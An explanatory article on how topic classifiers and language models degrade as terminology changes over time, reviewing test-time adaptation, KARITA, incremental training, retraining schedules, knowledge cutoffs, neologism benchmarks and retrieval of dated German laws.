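*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled documents it has to classify. One common approach, *entropy minimisation*, changes the model's parameters to make its predictions more certain. The idea is that a good classifier's predictions are usually certain, so making the model's predictions on new documents more certain should fit it to them.

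The physics example shows the danger. The old classifier gave a vision paper a score of 2.0 towards physics, which is a confidence of 88 percent in the wrong label. If the classifier gives physics a score z and a probability p, the slope of the entropy H with respect to the score is

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p)

To reduce entropy, the method moves the score against this slope. Here the slope is −2.0 × 0.88 × 0.12, or −0.21, so a step of size 1 raises the score to 2.21 and the confidence to 90 percent. After ten such steps, the classifier is 97 percent confident that the vision paper is about physics.

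Real methods change parameters that many documents share instead of moving one score. Other papers can therefore shift the vision paper's prediction towards the right label, and the method can help if most of the confident predictions are correct. But the vision paper's own contribution to the update always strengthens the label that the classifier already predicts for it.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions, EATA and SAR. EATA learns only from documents about which the model is already fairly certain, and it limits how far the parameters can move. This keeps the model from learning from its guesses, but it can still learn from its confident mistakes. SAR updates the parameters more cautiously. On computer science abstracts, EATA lowered the micro F1 from 45.9 to 37.8. SAR raised it from 45.9 to 50.6, but the F1 averaged over individual abstracts stayed at 43.4.

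EATA's poor results may come partly from tasks in which a document can have several labels. If a correct label has a probability of 0.4, entropy minimisation pushes that probability towards zero, making the model even less likely to assign the label. EATA's recall on the abstracts did fall, from 40 to 33 percent, but its precision fell too, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation.

The AI-writing detector in *Hitting a Moving Target* is a more encouraging case. An adapted version performed well on the later human writing that the original had misclassified. But the detector has only two labels, and its predictions on AI writing had stayed fairly stable, so the adaptation mainly had to handle changes in one class. A topic classifier may have hundreds of labels whose vocabularies change at the same time.

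### Retraining on old papers that resemble new ones

KARITA, the method with which Liu and colleagues rewrite older documents, avoids trusting the old model's labels. It works as follows:

1. Flag new documents that look unusual or on which the model is uncertain, using the three scores described in the previous section.
2. For each flagged document, find the three most similar documents in the old labelled collection, by comparing embeddings.
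3. Replace terms in those old documents with synonyms, to bring their vocabulary closer to that of the new documents.
4. Train the model further on the rewritten documents with their original human labels, then go on to the next batch of new documents.

For example, the method might use a recent abstract about large language models to find an old abstract about statistical language models. It could then put the newer term into the old abstract, which a person labeled "computational linguistics", and train the classifier on the result.

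The table gives the micro F1 on later documents. The last row is for a model trained on labels from the later period.

| Method | Hospital notes | EU laws | Computer science abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.9 | 64.5 | 45.9 |
| EATA | 46.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Self-labelling | 52.3 | 62.4 | 46.0 |
| Incremental training | 55.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 |
| SAR | 52.0 | 64.2 | 50.6 |
| KARITA | 64.0 | 73.7 | 61.6 |
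| Labels from the later period | 76.7 | 86.1 | 72.2 |

KARITA closed about 60 percent of the gap on the abstracts, 47 percent on the hospital notes and 43 percent on the laws. These are large gains for a method that needs no new human labels, but models trained on recent labels still scored more than 10 points higher on every collection.

The gaps are also larger than most services would face. The old arXiv model learned from abstracts published up to 2010, and the researchers tested it on abstracts from 2021–2025, whereas a real service would also have labels from 2011 to 2020. KARITA had another advantage because it adapted to the whole later collection before predicting any labels, but a service has to label a 2021 paper before papers from 2025 exist.

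### How much the synonyms contribute

Liu and colleagues also ran KARITA without replacing any terms. The model then trained only on old documents in their original wording, chosen because they resembled new ones. These are the results for computer science abstracts:

| Version | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 45.9 | 34.9 |
| KARITA without synonyms | 61.0 | 43.7 |
| KARITA | 61.6 | 49.8 |

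The synonyms added only about half a point of micro F1, so about 97 percent of the total gain came from choosing the right old documents. Even that half point may be chance, because the researchers report two results for the same settings on the hospital notes, and these differ by 1.2 points.

This is probably because the choice of documents corrects the mix of topics. If recent abstracts are more often about machine learning, the old abstracts that resemble them will be too. Training on these makes the model more likely to predict the labels that have become common, even though it learns no new terms. When Liu and colleagues chose dissimilar old abstracts instead, the micro F1 was only 52.9.

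In macro F1, by contrast, which weights rare and common labels equally, synonyms account for 6.1 of the 15.0 points gained, or about 40 percent. A rare category has few labelled examples, so its classifier may depend on a handful of terms and perform much worse when authors replace them.

The synonyms also give the old classifier knowledge that the old collection does not contain. For abstracts and laws, most of this knowledge comes from GPT-4o-mini, a much newer model. The researchers gave it the full list of labels and asked for 3 to 10 terms per document. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024, so it had probably learned about many of the new terms from recent text.

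For the hospital notes, the synonyms came only from MeSH, for privacy reasons, and they still added 2.2 points of micro F1 and 4.0 of macro F1, so this help doesn't have to come from a language model. But the notes were from 2017–2019 and the synonyms were from the 2025 edition of MeSH. A service working in 2019 would have had only the synonyms that NLM had listed by then.

A fairer test would use only documents newer than every source of synonyms. It should also include GPT-4o-mini as a classifier, a comparison Liu and colleagues do not report. If a language model can identify which label a new term indicates, a service might do better to have it label the paper directly.

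Replacing an old term with a correct newer synonym can still pair the new term with an outdated label. If authors now file many papers on large language models under machine learning, a classifier trained on an old abstract labelled computational linguistics will learn only part of current practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that KARITA does not explicitly model entirely new concepts or changes in a label's meaning.

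### Training in order of date

Developers can also change how they train on the labels they already have. Yao and colleagues compared such methods by training each one on earlier arXiv titles and testing it on later ones.

| Training method | Accuracy on later titles |
|---|---|
| All years together | 45.9% |
| Year by year, oldest first | 50.3% |
| LISA | 47.8% |
| Mixup | 45.1% |
| Averaging parameters during training | 44.4% |
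| CORAL | 42.3% |
| GroupDRO | 39.1% |
| IRM | 35.8% |

*Incremental training* trains the model on the years in order, so the most recent labels influence it last and most strongly. The model trained on all years together was 53.8 percent accurate on held-out titles from the training period. If later titles are about as hard as these, incremental training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

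Three other versions of incremental training include safeguards against forgetting older data, such as penalising changes to parameters that mattered for earlier years. They scored between 50.2 and 50.4 percent. The gain seems to have come from the order of the data, and the safeguards added nothing measurable.

CORAL, GroupDRO and IRM do almost the opposite. They treat overlapping spans of years as separate groups and train the model to rely on patterns that hold in all of them. CORAL makes the model's representations of different groups more similar, GroupDRO gives the most weight to the group with the worst results, and IRM trains a single predictor to suit every group. This should help if the model relies on short-lived patterns, but it can make the model rely less on a term that became useful only recently. On arXiv titles, all three methods did worse than ordinary training.

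Mixup and LISA train on blends of two examples, with LISA blending examples that share a label. LISA was the only method outside the incremental group to beat ordinary training on arXiv titles. On news headlines, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 70.0 percent compared with 70.4.

Incremental training doesn't help everywhere either. On the same headlines, it lowered accuracy to 69.6 percent. Liu and colleagues tested a version that *ChronosLex* (2024) had introduced for legal texts. It raised micro F1 by 3.9 points on computer science abstracts but lowered it by 2.6 points on EU laws. The newest EU laws in the training data dated from 1985, while the test laws dated from 2011–2016. Favouring the newest labels is unlikely to help much across a gap of at least 26 years.

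### Spending a fixed budget on labels

Thomas and colleagues tested how much recent labels help, using reports of software vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database. The task is to name the type of programming weakness behind each vulnerability. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, on labelled reports from either all earlier years or only the latest one, keeping the number of reports the same, and then tested it on reports from the following year.

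The recent reports gave better results in all 20 combinations of test year and budget, by 2.63 points on average. Both models had to stay within the same budget, so the result doesn't mean that a service should throw away its old labels. A service that already has them can add recent ones.

Adding labels over time can also improve a classifier. In *Managing the Data Deluge* (2013), Gobeill and colleagues compared two systems for assigning Gene Ontology codes to papers. One matched a paper's text with the names and synonyms of the codes, and the other took codes from similar papers that curators had already annotated. The system that used annotated papers improved steadily as curators annotated more of them. The system that matched names improved much less, although the Gene Ontology had gained many synonyms.

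That comparison suggests that labelled papers can help more than a longer list of synonyms. It doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of newer ones, because the collection became both larger and more recent.

The date of unlabelled text matters more in some fields than in others. Thomas and colleagues continued pretraining their models on PubMed or arXiv text from a single year, then measured how well the models predicted the next year's text. The newest text was always best on PubMed, but in only 12 of 18 cases on arXiv. Even on arXiv, it always beat text five years older.

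They found a similar difference when they pretrained models from scratch on web pages. Using only the last five years of pages usually gave better predictions of the next year's PubMed text than using all earlier years, but it had no clear advantage on arXiv. All of these tests measured perplexity, and the experiments of Luu and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on old labels might not improve as much.

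A service could also replace its pretrained model and keep the old labels. In the experiments of Agarwal and Nenkova, whether this was better than buying new labels depended on the task:

| Task | BERT, newest labels | RoBERTa, oldest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Section of a news article | 86.2 | 78.2 |

In recognizing names in tweets, RoBERTa trained on labels from 2014 did slightly better than BERT trained on labels from 2018. In classifying news articles by section, new labels raised the score by 8 points more than switching to the better model did. RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps in time with the test documents, so a service that handles documents newer than the pretraining text would probably gain somewhat less from switching models.

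### How many old labels to keep

Old labels give a model more examples, but they also make the average example more out of date. A simple calculation shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a service gets the same number of labels every year and trains on the latest w years. If the error from having too few examples shrinks in proportion to their number, and the error from outdated examples grows with their average age, then

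extra error = A/w + d × (w − 1)/2

Here A is the extra error from having only one year of labels, and d is the error added by each year of average age. The extra error is smallest when w = √(2A/d). The table uses invented values, with d set to 1 point and A set to 8 points for a common heading and 32 for a rare one.

| Years of labels kept | Extra error, common heading | Extra error, rare heading |
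|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

Four years of labels are best for the common heading and eight for the rare one. This fits the MEDLINE results of Papanikolaou and colleagues, in which rare headings benefited from slightly older articles than common ones did.

A service can therefore use different cut-offs for different headings. It can also avoid a sharp cut-off by using older examples less often. Thomas and colleagues recommend this for pretraining text and advise against discarding old text altogether.

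The service should correct or leave out labels that follow an abandoned rule. For example, articles on tauopathies that indexers filed under "tau Proteins" before 2002 train a model to assign the wrong heading, even if there are only a few of them. If NLM has only renamed a heading, a program can update the old labels, but if NLM has split one heading into two, someone may have to look at the articles again.

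### When to retrain

How often to retrain depends on how fast the model falls behind and how much new labels cost. Suppose a service labels N papers a year, and the accuracy of its model falls behind that of a newly trained one by a fraction r each year. If it retrains every T years, the model is behind by r × T/2 on average. Let C be the cost of retraining, including the new labels, expressed as the number of mistakes that would cost the same. The total cost per year is then

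N × r × T/2 + C/T

The combined yearly cost of mistakes and retraining is lowest when the model is retrained every T = √(2C/(N × r)) years, where N is the number of papers a year, r is the accuracy lost per year, and C is the cost of retraining, measured in mistakes. With 100,000 papers a year, a loss of 2 points a year and a retraining cost equal to 4,000 mistakes, the best interval is two years. If the loss is 8 points a year, the best interval is one year, so a model that loses accuracy four times as fast needs retraining only twice as often. These rates are close to those Luu and colleagues found for the AI conference task and the political party task.

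The loss in this formula is the benefit of adaptation, not the fall in the old model's score. The service can measure it only by occasionally training a new model and comparing it with the old one.

The formula also assumes that accuracy falls steadily, so it doesn't apply after a sudden change. If a pandemic or a revised list of headings lowers accuracy by 10 points, the same service makes about 830 extra mistakes a month. Retraining would then pay for itself in about five months if it restored all the lost accuracy. The service should start collecting new labels at once, even if it retrained recently.

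It should also test the new model on recent papers before switching to it. Suppose that on 10 percent of papers, one model is right and the other is wrong. With 200 labelled papers, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real improvement of 2.6 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 papers, the standard error is 1 point.

Recent labels are also useful for choosing training data. Thomas and colleagues chose which year of arXiv text to use for continued pretraining by checking which gave the lowest perplexity on the current year's text. Compared with always using the newest text, this reduced the average shortfall from the best choice by 87 percent. Perplexity needs no labels, but a service that wants better headings has to compare its classifiers on labelled papers. After testing, it can add those papers to the next model's training data.

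## Whether larger and newer language models still have the problem

Instead of training a classifier, a service can give a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, an abstract and a list of headings and ask which headings apply. Changing terminology will probably harm such a model less, because developers release new versions often and train them on far more text than BERT was trained on. Papers also often define the new terms they use, and the model can use those definitions. If a paper doesn't define a term, many of these models can search the web for it.

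Unlike an older classifier, a language model can also assign a heading that NLM introduced after the model was trained, if the prompt lists it. Thomas and colleagues listed all 172 arXiv categories in the prompt when they tested open models. The list has to match the labels people used at the time, so they had to restore three older codes, such as cs.NA for numerical analysis, where arXiv now uses math.NA.

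### Larger models and new words

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues found that a model with 60 percent more parameters went out of date at the same rate as a smaller one, although its perplexity was 5.5 percent lower. By the end of 2019, the smaller model with recent training data predicted news better than the larger model without it.

Increasing model size still made up for some of the loss. In the smaller news collection, the out-of-date model had a perplexity of 22.45. Lowering that by 5.5 percent gives about 21.2, almost the same as the up-to-date model's 21.11. In the larger news collection, the same reduction would give 20.2, still well above the up-to-date model's 18.4.

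A 60 percent difference in size is small by current standards. Thomas and colleagues tested open models ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and even across that range the larger model isn't always better. In some cases, which of two sizes of the same model performed better depended on the year the documents came from.

Larger models show a clearer advantage in tests on new words. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases for *NEO-BENCH* that emerged around 2020–2023, such as "doomscrolling" and "long covid". The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were about 10 percent more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter versions at choosing the missing word in a passage, and about 6 percent more accurate at defining the new words.

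Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *CNeo-Bench*, asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese expressions, mostly internet slang. The table shows each model's size in billions of parameters and the share of expressions it defined correctly.

| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 5.0% (1) | 7.3% (3) | 13.3% (11) |
| Gemma 3 | 15.7% (4) | 23.4% (12) | 28.7% (27) |
| Qwen3 | 23.5% (4) | 29.4% (8) | 35.3% (32) |

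Accuracy rose with size in all three families, but even the largest of these models defined barely a third of the expressions. The best model overall, Kimi-K2.5, scored 67.7 percent, up from 61.3 percent for an earlier Kimi model. GPT-5.1 scored only 50.9 percent, below all the leading Chinese models. A model's size and the coverage of its training text therefore both seem to matter.

These scores don't measure how much accuracy a model loses after its training ends. The expressions are undated, and some are old, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. A model that defines few slang terms may still handle the vocabulary of research papers well.

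*KoAGE* (2026), a test of Korean neologisms, is more relevant to an indexing service because it dates every word and separates results for words from before and after each model's training cutoff. Another Korean test, *KoNeoBench* (2026), doesn't measure how well models handle existing words that have taken on new meanings. It leaves them out because it is hard to establish when a new meaning first appeared.

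### Changing one word in a sentence

Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the term-replacement test proposed earlier. They took 100 English sentences that each contained a new word and made a second version of each, replacing the new word with a common one. People then judged Chinese translations of both versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems correctly translated 34 to 47 percent of the original sentences, but 67 to 73 percent of the altered ones.

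This is much stronger evidence that the word itself causes errors than a correlation between vocabulary and accuracy would be, because the rest of the sentence stayed the same. But the replacements were not exact synonyms, so some altered sentences may have been easier for other reasons. Translation also depends on every word, while a topic classifier can often rely on the words around a new term.

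Words that emerged before 2020 also lowered the share of correct translations, although they had more time to enter the training data. One reason is that some are existing words with new meanings, such as the verb "ice", which can now mean parking a petrol or diesel car in a charging space for electric cars. Of the three kinds of neologism in the test, this kind had the lowest perplexity but the fewest correct definitions and translations. The models tended to give the most common older meaning.

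Entirely new words had the highest perplexity, and the tokenizer split them into the shortest pieces, yet they had the highest share of good translations. A service that tries to detect problem terms by counting word pieces or measuring perplexity would therefore tend to miss the reused terms, which cause more errors.

### Results by year for GPT-5.6

Both versions of GPT-5.6 that Thomas and colleagues tested, Sol and Luna, were worse at predicting citations for newer papers but better at answering questions about newer news articles. The decline on newer papers might suggest that the models' training data were out of date.

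A *knowledge cutoff* is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. OpenAI's documentation pages for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna both list 16 February 2026. The citation test uses papers from 2012 to 2025, and the news questions come from articles published between 2007 and 2020. All of these documents predate the cutoff, so the decline on citations begins before it.

Another possible explanation is that newer articles cite more papers, which would make the citation task harder. The model receives a paragraph with its citations hidden and has to fill each gap by choosing from all the papers cited in the article, using their titles and abstracts. A random guess is correct 5 percent of the time with 20 candidates and 2.5 percent of the time with 40. The training data may also contain more discussion of older papers, which would make their citations easier to predict.

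For the news questions, the model gets no article and has to answer from what it learned in training. Later events may have more coverage on the web. To separate such differences from the effect of outdated training data, researchers would have to compare models with different cutoffs on the same documents. Agarwal and Nenkova's results showed that following one model's scores over the years can't separate the two.

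Accuracy can also vary with a post's date when the input includes images. Thomas and colleagues had two Gemma 3 models classify Reddit posts, each with a picture and a title, as true or fake. The models were substantially more accurate on posts from 2019 than on posts from 2012, although all the posts were years older than the models' August 2024 training data cutoff.

The GPT-5.6 results may also understate what the models can do. Thomas and colleagues turned off reasoning and gave the models no tools, whereas Sol reasons at a medium level by default and can search the web.

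### Why a knowledge cutoff is not a sharp line

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, about five months after the model's training cutoff. If a service switched to a new model every six months, and each one had a similar delay, the cutoff would always be 5 to 11 months in the past. That is much more recent than the cutoff for MTIX, whose training articles end in 2022, but the service would still label papers newer than its model's training data.

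A model also may not have learned equally well from everything published before its stated cutoff date. *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which Thomas and colleagues cite, found that a model's effective cutoff varies widely between sources of training data. For example, a model might have learned from news up to one date but from research papers only up to a much earlier one.

The cutoff is likely to be blurred, partly because people keep writing about a subject long after it first appears. A method published a month before the cutoff might appear in only a few preprints, while one published three years earlier also appears in reviews, textbooks and thousands of later papers. The model therefore has far fewer examples of the newer method, even though both fall within the training period. A model can also learn about some things before they happen. For example, governments often publish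 new laws months before they take effect.

Older text can also outweigh newer text that contradicts it. Suppose a model's training data include 50 older papers that recommend a treatment and 5 recent ones that advise against it. Training rewards the model for predicting all of this text, so it may learn to favour the older recommendation.

A study by Vladika and colleagues, described in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), fits this explanation. It tested eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models did much worse on questions that required the latest answer, and often gave an outdated one. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the large share of older literature in the training data.

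Prior and colleagues also describe FreshBench, a test built from dated arXiv papers, news articles and Wikipedia edits. On this test, newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release. This may be partly because newer models start with higher accuracy. If a newer model has learned more about events before its release, its accuracy can drop further on later events.

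### Supplying a missing term in the prompt

A model can sometimes label a paper on a new subject correctly without having learned the subject's name in training, if the prompt defines it. Suppose the prompt contains an abstract about "ControlNet" and the sentence "ControlNet uses a sketch or a pose to guide an image generator." Attention lets the model use "image generator" to interpret the new name, so it can connect the paper to computer vision. The model's parameters don't change, so the definition has to be in the prompt every time.

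The same method works for headings. A service can add each heading's definition to the prompt, with a note on when indexers use it. For "Tauopathies", for example, the service could add that this heading replaces "tau Proteins" for articles about the diseases. Old training data would matter less if the model followed the note.

In one test by Zhao and colleagues, context helped models a lot with reused terms. Each model saw four sentences containing the same word and had to choose the one that used its new meaning. Qwen3-4B could define only 28 percent of these words in their new meaning, but it chose the right sentence 87 percent of the time. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 55 and 96 percent. The task is easier than it looks, because the other three sentences used the standard meaning, so a model could pick the odd one out without working out what the word meant in it.

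Zhao and colleagues selected 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. Adding up to three examples to the prompt fixed many of the errors, but a noticeable share remained.

A model may be able to define a new term but still handle it badly in another task. In Zheng and colleagues' translation experiment, GPT-4 passed three checks on the meaning of 64 of the 100 new words, but it produced a good translation for only 53 percent of the sentences with those words. A service should therefore test whether definitions improve its labels, not only whether the model can repeat them.

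Someone also has to notice that a term needs a definition, which is harder when a familiar word such as "diffusion" has taken on a new meaning than when the word itself is new.

### When the search system is out of date

Instead of writing definitions by hand, a service can have a program search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the prompt. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The collection can grow every day without any change to the language model.

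Many search systems represent texts as embeddings. As *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* explains, one encoder computes the query's embedding and another computes each document's. The system then ranks the documents by the dot product:

score = Σ (query number × document number)

where the sum runs over the positions in the two embeddings. The encoders are neural networks with training periods of their own, so a new term can mislead them too.

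In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for engineering and the second for images. An old encoder might split the query "ControlNet" into "Control" and "Net" and give it the embedding (0.8, 0.3). A paper on industrial control systems has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), and the paper that introduces ControlNet has (0.3, 0.9). The control systems paper scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 and the ControlNet paper scores 0.51, so the system ranks the wrong paper first. If a newer encoder gave the query the embedding (0.2, 0.9), the control systems paper would score 0.27 and the ControlNet paper 0.87, so the right paper would come first.

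This failure is easy to overlook because the system always returns the closest documents, even if none is relevant. Replacing the document encoder for a large collection also takes a lot of computation, because the new encoder has to recompute every document's stored embedding.

Searching for exact words avoids part of the problem because it finds "ControlNet" in any document that contains the name, however new the name is. But a search for "mpox" would miss older papers that use only "monkeypox", and a search for "diffusion" would return papers on both physics and image generation. A service could combine exact-word search with model-based search and add a list of synonyms.

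### Laws that changed after training

Prior and colleagues tested how much retrieval helps when a model's training data are out of date. They wrote 115 questions about German law whose answers depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, the training cutoff they assumed for ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024 but has allowed email since, so a model that applies the old rule gives the wrong answer.

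Each model answered the questions without help, with web search, and with each of two systems that retrieved legal texts. Both systems used a program to find the date in the question and exclude versions of the law not in force on that date. One system then chose from the remaining texts by embedding, and the other had the model choose from the law's table of contents. The table shows the share of answers with full marks for the outcome and for the legal reasoning.

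| Help | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Dated laws, by embedding | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |
| Dated laws, by table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. Both models scored lower than that without help. This suggests that they were applying the old rules, since the questions were designed so that the old rules lead to the wrong outcome.

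The questions are a deliberate worst case because each one depends on a change in the law, so the results don't measure how often a model would be wrong about German law in general. Another language model wrote the questions, and legal experts kept only 312 of the 697 generated for the whole study. A language model also graded the answers, although its grades agreed well with an expert's on a sample.

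Finding the right version of the law mattered more than the search method. The two retrieval systems did about equally well, but accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter in a smaller test. Slightly outdated embeddings may do little harm here, because an amended law often keeps most of its wording. Searching for a newly coined scientific term would be a harder test of the encoder.

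Web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 much less than the dated laws did. Searching was optional for both models. ChatGPT-5.1 may not have searched when its training data contained a clear rule and nothing in the question prompted it to check for a newer one. Or it may have searched and found pages about the old law. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Newer training data can cause the opposite error. Prior and colleagues also asked newer models about older cases, for which a superseded law gives the right answer. Without help, ChatGPT-5.2 got the outcome right in 50 percent of questions about a single provision, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 35 percent. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because searches tend to return current versions of the law. A library that uses a new model to index its archive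 could have a similar problem if it wants to keep the headings that applied when the articles appeared.

### Whether the models decline to answer

Outdated answers would do less harm if the models gave them with low confidence. Prior and colleagues told the models to reply with a fixed sentence if they lacked the information to answer. The study did not ask for confidence levels, so the number of these refusals gives only a rough idea of whether the models were less confident about laws that had changed after their cutoff.

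ChatGPT-5.1 never refused to answer, although it missed full marks for the outcome on 69 of the 115 questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and got full marks for the outcome 28 times. It answered the other 65 questions at least partly wrongly, so it refused only about a quarter of the questions it could not answer correctly.

The instructions make these numbers harder to interpret. They were to rely solely on the legal texts provided, but the test without help included none. A model that followed the instructions literally would have refused every question, so the refusals may reflect how literally each model followed them as well as how certain it was.

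With web search, neither model refused any questions, but ChatGPT-5.1 fell short of full marks for the outcome on 53 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 37 percent. Access to search results apparently led Claude to answer more often, even when it did not find the right law. A service that relies on refusals to pick out papers for review could therefore flag fewer papers after it adds web search, even though many of the labels are still wrong.

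A stated probability would be more useful than a refusal, because the service could choose its own threshold for review. To check whether these probabilities are reliable, the service could ask the model for a percentage with each label and run the calibration test described earlier on papers from before and after the model's cutoff.
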